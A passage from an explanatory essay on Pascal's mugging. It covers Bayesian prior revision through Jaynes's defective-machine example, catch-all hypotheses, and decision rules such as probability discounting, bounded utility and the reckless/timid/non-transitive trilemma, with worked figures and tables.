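But the threat of exploitation can't justify refusal if the victim values a googolplex lives a googolplex times as much as one. Losing all his money to liars would be trivial compared with even a 10^-331 chance of saving that many people. Mennen replies that such a victim would keep paying false muggers and then desperately seek more money to give them. Mowshowitz answers that the victim's choice is also linked to the choices of similar people in other worlds, including those the mugger claims to control, so the loss from a bad policy may be as large as the promised gain. That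 loss could offset the gain, but only if the victim can say how many such people there are and how closely their choices match his, and the mugger can always name a larger number.

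## Revising a prior after seeing what it ruled out

A victim who sees the sky split open may decide that his prior was wrong. Bayes' rule has no step for revising the prior, because it takes the prior as given. It can still greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis that seemed hopeless, if the reasoner listed it beforehand with a probability above zero.

### A dead hypothesis

Jaynes's example in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* is a factory with eleven machines. Ten of them make one bad item in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector tests items from a box without knowing which machine filled it. Before any tests, the odds are 10 to 1 that the box is one-sixth bad. Each bad item adds 3 dB in favour of "one-third bad", and each good item subtracts about 1 dB.

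Suppose the first 50 items are all bad. They add 150 dB, so the inspector should be practically certain that one third of the box is bad. Nobody would believe this, since such a box would produce 50 bad items in a row only once in about 7 × 10^23 attempts. A program would reach this conclusion if its users gave it only two possibilities, and Jaynes compares such a program to a small child who believes whatever adults say.

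He therefore adds a third hypothesis, that the machine broke down and 99% of its items are bad, with a prior of 10^-6. After m bad items in a row, the probabilities of the three hypotheses are in proportion to

> one-sixth bad: 10/11 × (1/6)^m
>
> one-third bad: 1/11 × (1/3)^m
>
> 99% bad: 10^-6 × 0.99^m

A bad item is 5.94 times as probable if 99% of the box is bad as it is if one-sixth of the box is bad. After m bad items, the third hypothesis overtakes the first if 5.94^m exceeds about 909,000, which takes eight items. It overtakes the second if 2.97^m exceeds about 90,900, which takes eleven.

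| Bad items in a row | One-sixth bad | One-third bad | 99% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 38.4% | 61.5% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 90.4% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 62.6% | 36.8% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| 15 | 0.0002% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Belief in "one-third bad" peaks after seven bad items and then falls. Jaynes explains that a hypothesis gains or loses mainly against its strongest rival at the time. Each bad item adds 3 dB to "one-third bad" while the strongest rival is "one-sixth bad", but subtracts 4.7 dB once "99% bad" becomes the strongest rival.

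In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, the version of this passage in his later textbook, Jaynes compares the third hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which nobody uses until there is a fire. During an ordinary inspection, the hypothesis is "dead". One good item lowers its evidence relative to "one-third bad" by 18 dB, about as much as four bad items raise it, so the hypothesis won't become probable in a long test unless at least 79% of the items are bad.

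The hypothesis could recover only because the inspector had kept its probability small but above zero. With a prior of 10^-100, it would have taken 210 bad items in a row for it to overtake the others. If the inspector had stored 10^-6 in 16-bit fixed point, the value would have rounded to zero, and no number of bad items could have raised it.

Jaynes considered making his imaginary reasoning program sceptical automatically but decided against it, because he thought it would be dangerous for the program to become sceptical in an uncontrolled way when told something startling but true. Its users therefore have to think of the reserve hypotheses themselves.

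One of those hypotheses should be tampering. Someone who wants the inspector to reject the box could put eleven bad items on top, and a program with only the three hypotheses would rate a broken machine as the most probable explanation. Suppose the inspector also lists tampering, with a prior of 10^-4, and assumes that a tamperer would always produce an unbroken run of bad items. Tampering then becomes more probable than either ordinary hypothesis after seven bad items, and after eleven it is over 100 times more probable than a broken machine. The inspector can then check for tampering by testing items from the bottom of the box.

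### When the right hypothesis is missing

Suppose a quarter of the items are bad, which is not one of the inspector's hypotheses, and he finds 2,500 bad items among 10,000. This rate fits "one-third bad" slightly better than "one-sixth bad", by an average of 0.026 dB per item. After 10,000 items, he has odds of 247 dB in favour of the false hypothesis "one-third bad". The reserve hypothesis that 99% are bad doesn't help, because it fits the data far worse than the other two.

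In a related exercise, Jaynes asks his readers what happens if they add a hypothesis that a quarter of the items are bad. With a prior of 10^-6, it would overtake the others after about 700 items, far more than eleven, because a quarter is close to both a third and a sixth. If the inspector never lists this hypothesis, a test of the kind that Cournot's principle supports would show that "one-third bad" fits badly, but wouldn't supply a replacement.

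### Questioning both numbers

Giving a hypothesis an absurdly small prior is little better than leaving it out. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers a claim with a prior of 10^-100 and evidence that favours it by ten billion to one. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 10^-90. Yudkowsky says a reasoner should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was badly estimated, rather than settle on this figure.

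Yudkowsky's reason is that someone with accurate priors and likelihood ratios should hardly ever see such strong evidence for a claim they thought so improbable. By Turing's theorem, a false claim can't gain evidence of ten billion to one more than once in ten billion tests on average, and under the prior, the claim is far less likely than that to be true. With one test a day, Yudkowsky says, such a reasoner should not expect to see this evidence until they are ten billion days old. Anyone who sees it sooner probably has the prior or the likelihood ratio wrong. He applies this only to claims distinctive enough to write down in advance, unlike an exact sequence of coin flips.

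Suppose the reasoner got 10^-100 by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, each of them 10^-10. On rechecking, he notices that the first condition would guarantee the other nine, so the prior should have been 10^-10 from the start. He may also notice a way to fake the evidence that limits its likelihood ratio to a million. The result depends on which of these corrections he makes:

| Prior | Posterior if the evidence is worth 10^10 | Posterior if it is worth 10^6 |
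|---|---|---|
| 10^-100 | 10^-90 | 10^-94 |
| 10^-10 | 1/2 | 10^-4 |

This departs from Bayes' rule, in which the evidence changes the posterior but never the prior. That restriction keeps the reasoner from counting the same evidence twice, as he would if he raised his prior to 10^-10 merely because the evidence was impressive and then multiplied it by 10^10. The ten conditions avoid this problem because the mistake was there before he saw the evidence. The evidence gave him a reason to look for the mistake, but the correction doesn't depend on the evidence.

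Yudkowsky defends the departure by pointing out that no reasoner knows everything that follows from their own assumptions. Suppose a mathematician accepts some axioms and gives a theorem X a probability of 50%, without knowing that it follows from them. A colleague then shows her a lemma Y that probably follows from the axioms and clearly implies X. She now gives "X and Y" a probability of 90%. Two statements together can't be more probable than one of them alone, so she also raises her probability for X to at least 90%. She has observed nothing new about the world, but has learned more about what her axioms imply. Yudkowsky thinks a prior of 10^-100 can be wrong in the same way, since it also comes from reasoning that the person has not fully worked out.

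The comparison justifies rechecking a prior but doesn't determine what the new prior should be. The lemma gives the mathematician a specific reason to believe X, whereas a hole in the sky doesn't show which step of an earlier calculation was wrong. Yudkowsky calls this part of his proposal "a tad underspecified".

A reasoner can sometimes get the same benefit within Bayes' rule by allowing for mistakes in advance, as Ord and colleagues recommend. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the calculation that gave a prior of 10^-100 is wrong, and that the claim would have a probability of one in a million if it were. The prior is then 10^-12, and evidence of ten billion to one raises it to 1%. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can make such an allowance for every possible claim, so he would rather give most claims tiny probabilities and reconsider only those that strong evidence supports. His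 approach saves effort, but a reasoner who uses it will seldom look for mistakes that made a prior too high.

If the reasoner asks only whether the prior was wrong, a cheat can easily exploit the proposal by staging a surprise so that the victim raises the prior. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his imagined self offers to listen while the mugger explains how to estimate probabilities. If the display was a trick, this lets the mugger choose the new prior. A safer rule is to accept only corrections that the reasoner can check without relying on whoever produced the surprise. The ten conditions pass this test because the reasoner can see for himself that the first guarantees the others.

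Questioning only the evidence is also a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that someone can accept a prior of one in a million without question, then explain away everything that might overcome it. For example, a person who thinks they may belong to a large class of deluded people can dismiss each new argument as another delusion. That person will never change their mind, even though their prior was not especially low.

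### Evidence that is only imagined

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky imagines the sky splitting open and hands over five dollars. Back in an ordinary alley, the mugger answers Yudkowsky's proposal by pointing out that he has just admitted such a display would persuade him. The mugger argues that no display could have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), so Yudkowsky's prior for the mugger's claim must already be at least 10^-(10^26). Multiplying even that prior by 3^^^3 lives would give him an overwhelming reason to pay without seeing anything.

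This argument uses Good's device of imaginary results, a way to infer someone's prior from how they would respond to imagined evidence. Here it is used to challenge the prior that person stated. The figures are less extreme if the risk of hallucination limits the display's Bayes factor to 10^12, as in the previous section. Someone who would reach even odds after seeing the display must then have a prior of 10^-12.

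Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent but still refuses to pay. He says the mugger must show him the evidence, and "you can't just ask me to imagine it". He is right that an imagined display is not evidence, since anybody can describe one. But the mugger is using it only to measure a belief that Yudkowsky already has, and Good's device doesn't require a real experiment.

The comparison with mathematics doesn't support this reply. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a valid proof has an infinite likelihood ratio. The mathematician can therefore be sure that a proof would persuade her, however low her prior for the theorem. A man without powers might seem to split the sky because the victim could be hallucinating, so the display's likelihood ratio is finite. Anyone who says the display would persuade them has therefore set a minimum for their prior.

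If Yudkowsky thinks there is a 1% chance that his reasoning contains a mistake, and that correcting it would raise the prior to 10^-6, then he should already be using a prior of about 10^-8. He could reply that he doesn't know what he would find when he rechecked his reasoning, but that reply works only if he can't put any number on the chance of a mistake.

A better answer is to deny that the display would persuade him of the mugger's exact claim. The mugger could name any of more than 10^12 different numbers of lives, and at most one claim to save exactly that many can be true. If the same display would bring each claim to even odds, each would need a prior of 10^-12, and these priors would add up to more than 1. So the display can't make every number the mugger might name believable, though it could convince him that the man has strange powers.

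This answer lets the reasoner be consistent without dismissing the display. It doesn't show that the prior probability that a vast number of lives are at stake is low enough to make paying a bad bet.

### Leaving room for something else

A reasoner can also prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something not on my list", a hypothesis that philosophers call a catch-all. To update that probability, he has to specify how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. For the box of items, he could spread the reserved probability evenly over every bad rate from 0 to 100%. Robert (2011) reports in the lecture slides *Probability Theory revisited* that Jaynes also moved from his three rates to a continuous range.

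A catch-all hypothesis that treats every rate of bad items as equally likely gives m bad items in a row a probability of 1/(m + 1). With a prior probability of 10^-6 reserved for it, the catch-all becomes more probable than "one-third bad" after 13 bad items in a row, compared with 11 for the specific hypothesis that 99% are bad. If a quarter of the items are bad, it becomes more probable after about 900 items, compared with 700 for a hypothesis that specifies the correct rate. Covering every rate therefore requires only a modest amount of extra evidence.

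But this catch-all still assumes that every item has the same chance of being bad. A reserve for anything else avoids that assumption, but gives no definite probability to the evidence. A rough figure is sometimes enough, though. Suppose the reserve treats all 2^50 sequences of 50 items as equally likely. After 50 bad items in a row, the reserve is about 7,000 times more probable than "one-third bad". The inspector then knows that something is wrong with his list of hypotheses, but the reserve gives the next item only a 50% chance of being bad.

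The inspector still has to choose a replacement. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *popper and jaynes* (2013) objects that fitting the data better is not enough reason to adopt a model, because many others might fit just as well. Eleven bad items in a row are evidence for a rate of 99%, but rates of 95% and 100% predict them almost equally well, within about 2 dB. Someone may also have sorted the box. To tell these explanations apart, the inspector needs more items, preferably from different parts of the box.

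A staged surprise helps a deceiver less here than it would under Yudkowsky's proposal. It raises the probability of everything missing from the list, including tricks, so it doesn't particularly favour the deceiver's own story. He gains only if the listener lets him explain what happened. But someone who only wants to discredit a correct model has an easier task. If the reserve is 10^-6, about 60 dB of staged anomalies will make "something else" as probable as that model.

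### Replacing the model

*The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) describes a reasoner who can consider only two models at a time. She uses one to make forecasts and draws another from a larger collection for comparison. After each observation, she multiplies each model's prior by the probability it gave to all the data so far. She keeps the model with the higher result and draws a new rival. She replaces her model rather than enlarging it, and never has to add up the probabilities of all the other models.

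Laskey proves that if the collection of models is finite and contains the correct one, the reasoner's forecasts will almost certainly converge to that model's forecasts. This holds even if the search tries the correct model very rarely, as long as it keeps returning to every model. Models invented to explain a few anomalies usually lose because their priors are low. Laskey compares the reasoner's sudden changes of model to the scientific revolutions described by the historian Thomas Kuhn.

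The method doesn't guarantee how soon the reasoner will find the correct model, and she can never find one that isn't in the collection. If no model in the collection is correct, she settles on the one that assigned the highest average log probability to what happened. For the box that is a quarter bad, this would again be "one-third bad" if the only other hypotheses were "one-sixth bad" and "99% bad".

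Scoring a new model also requires the reasoner to remember all her past data. Laskey therefore considers a forgetful reasoner who compares two models only on the observations from a fixed trial period. She never settles permanently, because the correct model could do badly in any trial. This happens less often with longer trials, but she also keeps a bad model for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them.

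Surprising results are easier to fake in short trials. Suppose a reasoner has tested 10,000 items and found that one sixth of them are bad. Her next trial has eight items, and the rival model she has drawn is "99% bad", with a prior of 10^-6. If a deceiver makes all eight items bad, the forgetful reasoner will switch models. A reasoner who remembered everything would not, because each of the roughly 8,300 good items she had seen would count against the rival by 19 dB. To fool the forgetful reasoner in a trial of 100 items, a deceiver would need to make at least 74 of them bad.

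Laskey also suggests that the models could belong to different forecasters, each of whom keeps their own score. The reasoner then doesn't need to remember the past data, because she can ask a forecaster how well their model has done, but she depends on honest answers. If one bad forecaster in 1,000 would invent an excellent record, then by the formula for a faulty channel, a reported record can't be worth more than 1,000 to 1, or 30 dB. She can raise this limit by counting only forecasts she received before the events.

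## Deciding whether to act on a tiny probability

Suppose a man has questioned his prior, checked all the evidence he can, and put the probability of the mugger's claim at 10^-20. If he maximizes expected value, a promise of 10^100 lives is worth 10^80 lives to him, so he should pay. To justify refusing, he could ignore very small probabilities, limit how much any outcome can be worth, or adopt a prior that makes the claim even less probable.

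### Ignoring small probabilities

The first idea comes from Nicolaus Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, who described a game of chance in a 1713 letter that appears in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (Bernoulli, 2013). He used a die, but in the familiar version someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with every tail before the first head. The probability of k tails followed by a head is 1/2^(k+1), and the prize is 2^k ducats, so each possible run adds half a ducat to the expected winnings. Because there are infinitely many possible runs, the expected winnings are infinite, yet few people would pay more than a small sum to play. In 1714 Bernoulli suggested that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

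The French naturalist Buffon set the limit for ignoring a probability at one in 10,000. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) explain in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* that his mortality tables gave a 56-year-old man about this chance of dying on any given day, and that Buffon thought such a man did not fear it. With this limit, only runs of up to 12 tails count in the St. Petersburg game, so the game is worth 6.5 ducats. Buffon had a child play it 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.91.

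His own example shows a weakness of the rule. A man who always ignored his daily one in 10,000 risk of dying would never make a will, yet that risk adds up to 3.6% in a year and over 30% in ten years, even if it doesn't rise with age.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the rule in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. A person treats small probabilities as zero and then maximizes expected utility as usual. The rule applies only to decisions, whereas Borel's thresholds concern what to believe. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, quote a more permissive version by Nicholas Smith. In his version, a rational person may ignore outcomes below some probability, which can differ for each gamble, but doesn't have to.

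Kaj Sotala's essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring a bet's probability of success if a person can expect less than one success from all the bets of that kind they could take in a lifetime. Sotala argues that maximizing expected value makes sense because someone who takes enough good bets will very probably end up ahead. But a person who took a bet with a 10^-21 chance of success every second for 60 years would take about 1.9 billion bets, and the chance that even one succeeded would be about two in a trillion.

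He doubts that one success is the right cutoff, because it would mean not wearing seat belts. He also considers 0.001 but has no principle for choosing between them. It is also unclear whose bets to count. If eight billion people took this bet every second for 60 years, the chance of at least one success would be about 1.5%.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also considers long series of decisions, but he uses them to defend expected value, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option that maximizes it. This argument is persuasive for risks common enough to occur several times in the series. It gives little support to paying the mugger, because even a very long series of such payments would almost certainly achieve nothing.

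### Small risks that add up

Under a threshold rule, the decision can depend on how someone describes a risk. A commenter on Sotala's essay imagines that an unhealthy diet adds one chance in a million of getting each of a million diseases. Someone who considers each disease separately will ignore them all, but if the diseases are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists this objection and three others. A person who ignores probabilities below 10^-4, for example, is indifferent between a risk of 10^-5 and one of 10^-9, and between a 10^-5 risk of one death and the same risk of a million deaths. They will also refuse any bet on an event they ignore, even a one-cent ticket with a 1-in-20,000 chance of winning $1 million.

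Risks from separate decisions also add up. Suppose a person faces 1,000 independent risks, each with a 10^-5 chance of costing them $1 million, and could remove each one for $1. Ignoring them all saves $1,000 but leaves about a 1% chance of losing at least $1 million, and the expected loss is $10,000. The commenter who imagined the million diseases also proposes an "inverse lottery" to profit from people who ignore tiny probabilities. Each of 10,000 players receives $1, except for one random player who must pay $20,000, so the organizer makes $10,001 each time.

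Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. For each outcome, the person asks how probable it is that things will turn out at least that well, and how probable it is that they will turn out at least that badly. If either probability is below the limit, the outcome is extreme, and the person uses it only to break ties. The million diseases now count, because the chance of an outcome at least as bad as one disease is 63%. Tail discounting also works when every exact outcome is improbable. For example, if someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year, each exact length has a probability of zero, so the original rule would ignore them all.

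However, a person who applies tail discounting to one decision at a time will still ignore each of the 1,000 risks. They could instead apply the limit to a plan for their whole life. They would then reject a plan to ignore all 1,000 risks, because it has a 1% chance of ending badly. But this requires knowing how many such risks lie ahead. Also, if they recalculated after removing 999 of the risks, they would ignore the last one, because only a 10^-5 risk would remain.

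Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Kosonen that people who discount small probabilities can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that discounting also requires a way to tell which improbable outcomes to ignore, and that any such procedure either brings back the extreme gambles that discounting was meant to prevent or causes other problems.

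### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

Bounded utility also stops the mugger. Suppose a person values saving n lives at

> n ÷ (1 + n ÷ 10^10)

For small n this is almost exactly n, but it never reaches 10^10, a little more than the number of people alive. At a probability of 10^-20, the mugger's promise is worth less than 10^-10 of a life, whatever number he names. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, five dollars saves 0.001 of a life on average. The person should therefore give the money to the charity unless the mugger's claim has a probability above 10^-13.

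The limit only helps if it is low enough. With a limit of 10^50 instead of 10^10, a large enough promise would still have an expected value of almost 10^30 lives. A commenter on Sotala's essay points out that someone with bounded utility should still pay the mugger something. With the 10^10 limit, that would be less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Saving more people is always better on this scale, but the extra value soon becomes small. Saving all eight billion people alive counts for only 4.4 billion lives. Saving 10^13 people for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number.

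Beckstead and Thomas object that with bounded utility, the value of helping people here can depend on what happens in places nobody can affect. Suppose a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect has an even chance of containing 10^23 happy people and is otherwise empty. One option creates 10^35 happy people in our galaxy if the distant galaxy is populated. The other has an overall probability of 5 × 10^-13 of creating 10^23 happy people here, and can do so only if the distant galaxy is empty. The first option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but someone who applies the formula to all the lives in both galaxies would value the second ten times as highly. This is because when the distant galaxy is populated, utility is already almost at its limit, so the new lives add almost nothing.

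They are even more doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, because each additional year of suffering seems no less bad than the one before. Without such a limit, a mugger can threaten to harm people instead of promising to save them.

### Insisting on a lower probability

Others keep unbounded utility and full expected value but choose a prior, such as the leverage penalty, that makes enormous effects extremely improbable. Critics call this dogmatic and backwards, because people should decide what is likely before deciding what to do, instead of choosing a belief for its convenient consequences.

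Defenders of dogmatism reply that everybody who prefers simple hypotheses does something similar. Nobody could learn from experience without some such preference, yet experience can't justify it without circular reasoning. This comparison makes dogmatism somewhat more defensible, but it doesn't justify any particular prior, since many priors would allow a person to learn.

One proposal is to base the prior on experience. Most actions have small effects, so their values might follow a bell curve. If the curve has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one life saved, the probability that an action saves at least 40 lives is below 10^-349. But vaccines have saved millions of people, so a prior this strict would have led their developers to dismiss good evidence that they worked. A less strict prior would avoid this mistake but give less protection against the mugger.

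Infinite rewards are a further difficulty. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that anyone who will always give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one must also, on modest assumptions, prefer any chance of infinite value to any sure finite good. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach, and it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of gaining and losing it always cancelled exactly. Giving infinite value a probability of exactly zero would rule it out, but this breaks Cromwell's rule.

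### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every policy for ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- **Reckless:** for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that the person prefers that chance of it to the certain good.
- **Timid:** however strictly one defines "slightly", there is some prize for which the person won't accept a slightly lower probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
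- **Non-transitive:** the person prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C.

In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, which raises the expected number of years from 1 to 9.99. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, or about 0.998, which multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99 again. After 50,000 such exchanges, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is 1.9 × 10^-22, so he will almost certainly die that night.

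The general proof works the same way. If the man is never timid, the devil can always make him prefer a ticket with a slightly lower chance of winning by offering a large enough prize. A finite number of these steps can bring the probability down to any level above zero. If the man's preferences are transitive, he must then prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes him reckless.

The table shows where three policies would stop, using the same utility formula as before with years in place of lives.

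| Policy | Exchanges accepted | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected value, no limit on utility | 50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 |
| Ignore probabilities below 10^-4 | 9,205 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Utility limited to 10^10 | 13 | 98.7% |

Buffon's limit hardly helps the man, because it stops him only when he has a 99.99% chance of dying that night. A sceptical prior could justify doubting the devil, but it wouldn't change the decision if the man knew the stated odds were correct.

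Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity with a raffle that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone can raise the prize to 10,000 lives, except that one winning ticket in 100 will save only 999. That seems clearly better, and so does repeating the change, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and reducing the smaller prize by one life. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and the smaller prize saves nobody. Someone with the bounded utility above would accept the changes until the main prize reached 10^22 lives. They would then refuse to multiply it by ten if that meant a one-in-1,000 chance of saving one person fewer.

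Someone who rejects transitivity can accept each of the devil's offers and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But if he owned the last ticket, he would pay to exchange it for the first, and the devil could then start again.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about the paradox, rejects the demand for a single policy. It argues that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is a reasonable excuse for not answering the devil consistently, but it doesn't help someone decide what to do instead or when values are large enough for the theory to fail.

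Philosophers have not agreed on which drawback to accept. Hájek and Jackson report that Wilkinson defends recklessness because he thinks the alternatives are worse, while Russell finds plausible principles on both sides. A limit on utility has a practical advantage for a person who may meet liars. Its strangest results involve choices between numbers of lives that no one is likely to face, but any stranger who can describe a large number could exploit a reckless person. That advantage is weaker for someone planning for the very long term, because the number of future people could easily exceed 10^10.

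### Risks with a measured frequency

Some small risks are still worth acting on. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, Francis points out that it would be unreasonably timid to refuse to go out for toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car. But it is sensible to look before crossing the road, even though the chance of an accident on any one crossing is tiny.

People can often measure tiny risks. If a particular fault had caused 100 crashes in 100 million flights, the risk would be about one in a million per flight, with a standard error of about 10% of that figure. An airline could compare the cost of preventing the fault with the expected harm, and its estimate would probably be roughly right.

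Insurance works the same way. Suppose ten million customers each have a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, give or take three, so a premium of a few dollars each would normally cover them. The insurer can rely on the average because it has so many customers, even though each one is very unlikely to make a claim. Customers have good reason to pay the premium because losing $1 million could hurt them more than a million times as much as losing $1.

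Records can't establish the probability that the mugger's promise is genuine in this way. If a billion strangers made such promises and none kept them, the records would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in a billion such promises are genuine. A figure of 10^-20 has to come from an argument about how the world works, and that argument may be flawed.

A small probability can be well supported without a record of past successes. Someone who knows how a lottery works can trust a figure of one in 44 million before anybody wins. Hájek and Jackson describe a case by Kaczmarek in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of people if someone gives her their wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems more reasonable than paying Pascal's mugger, although the chance of snow is tiny. This may be because weather records and physics support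 the chance of snow, while the mugger's story has no comparable support. A threshold on probability alone doesn't explain the difference.

Having little evidence for a probability estimate isn't a reason to treat the probability as zero, since new dangers also have no track record. Uncertainty about a probability doesn't make it smaller either. If 10^-10 and 10^-20 seem equally likely to be correct, their average is 5 × 10^-11, which is half the higher figure. The mugger's claim should have a low probability because liars can easily make it, not because its probability is hard to estimate.

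### Rough estimates and known limits

A rule is of little use if it requires more precision than the person has. Suppose the mugger promises 10^20 lives, and the victim can say only that the claim has a probability between 10^-25 and 10^-15. The expected number of lives then lies between 10^-5 and 100,000. At the lower end, the five dollars would do more good at the charity, and at the upper end, the victim should pay. A probability threshold of 10^-20 gives no clear answer either, because it falls inside the range. Under Buffon's limit, however, the victim should refuse at both ends. The same is true if utility is limited to 10^10, because the promise is then worth at most 10^-5 of a life.

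Some number formats, such as 16-bit fixed point, round very small probabilities to zero. A machine that uses one discounts those probabilities without anyone intending it, and no later evidence can raise them again. A reasoner who wants to ignore probabilities below a threshold should therefore store them accurately and treat them as zero only when making a decision.

A deceiver who knows a listener's threshold can work out how much evidence to fake. If the listener ignores probabilities below 10^-10 but puts no limit on utility, a mugger whose story starts with a probability of 10^-15 needs to fake 50 dB of evidence. Once the probability passes the threshold, he can claim that enough lives are at stake to justify any payment. How easily he can do this depends on how hard the evidence is to fake and how much the listener allows for trickery.

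With bounded utility, naming a larger number soon stops helping the mugger, so he has to make his story more probable. If the story starts at 10^-20 and the listener counts any display as at most 40 dB of evidence, its probability can reach only 10^-16. With utility limited to 10^10 lives, his promise is worth less than half a cent. But a clever mugger would tell a more believable story. One that starts at 10^-12 could reach 10^-8, and a promise to save far more than 10^10 people would be worth almost 100 lives. The listener would pay much more than five dollars, even though nearly everyone who told that story would be lying. A limit on utility protects against huge promises, but the listener still needs a good estimate of how often people fake the evidence.

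Someone who wants others to ignore a real danger can divide it into risks that each fall below the threshold for action. If a regulator ignores risks below 10^-4, a company can present a 1% risk of a serious accident as 1,000 separate risks of 10^-5. The regulator can prevent this by adding up the risks from all the company's operations and comparing the total with the threshold.
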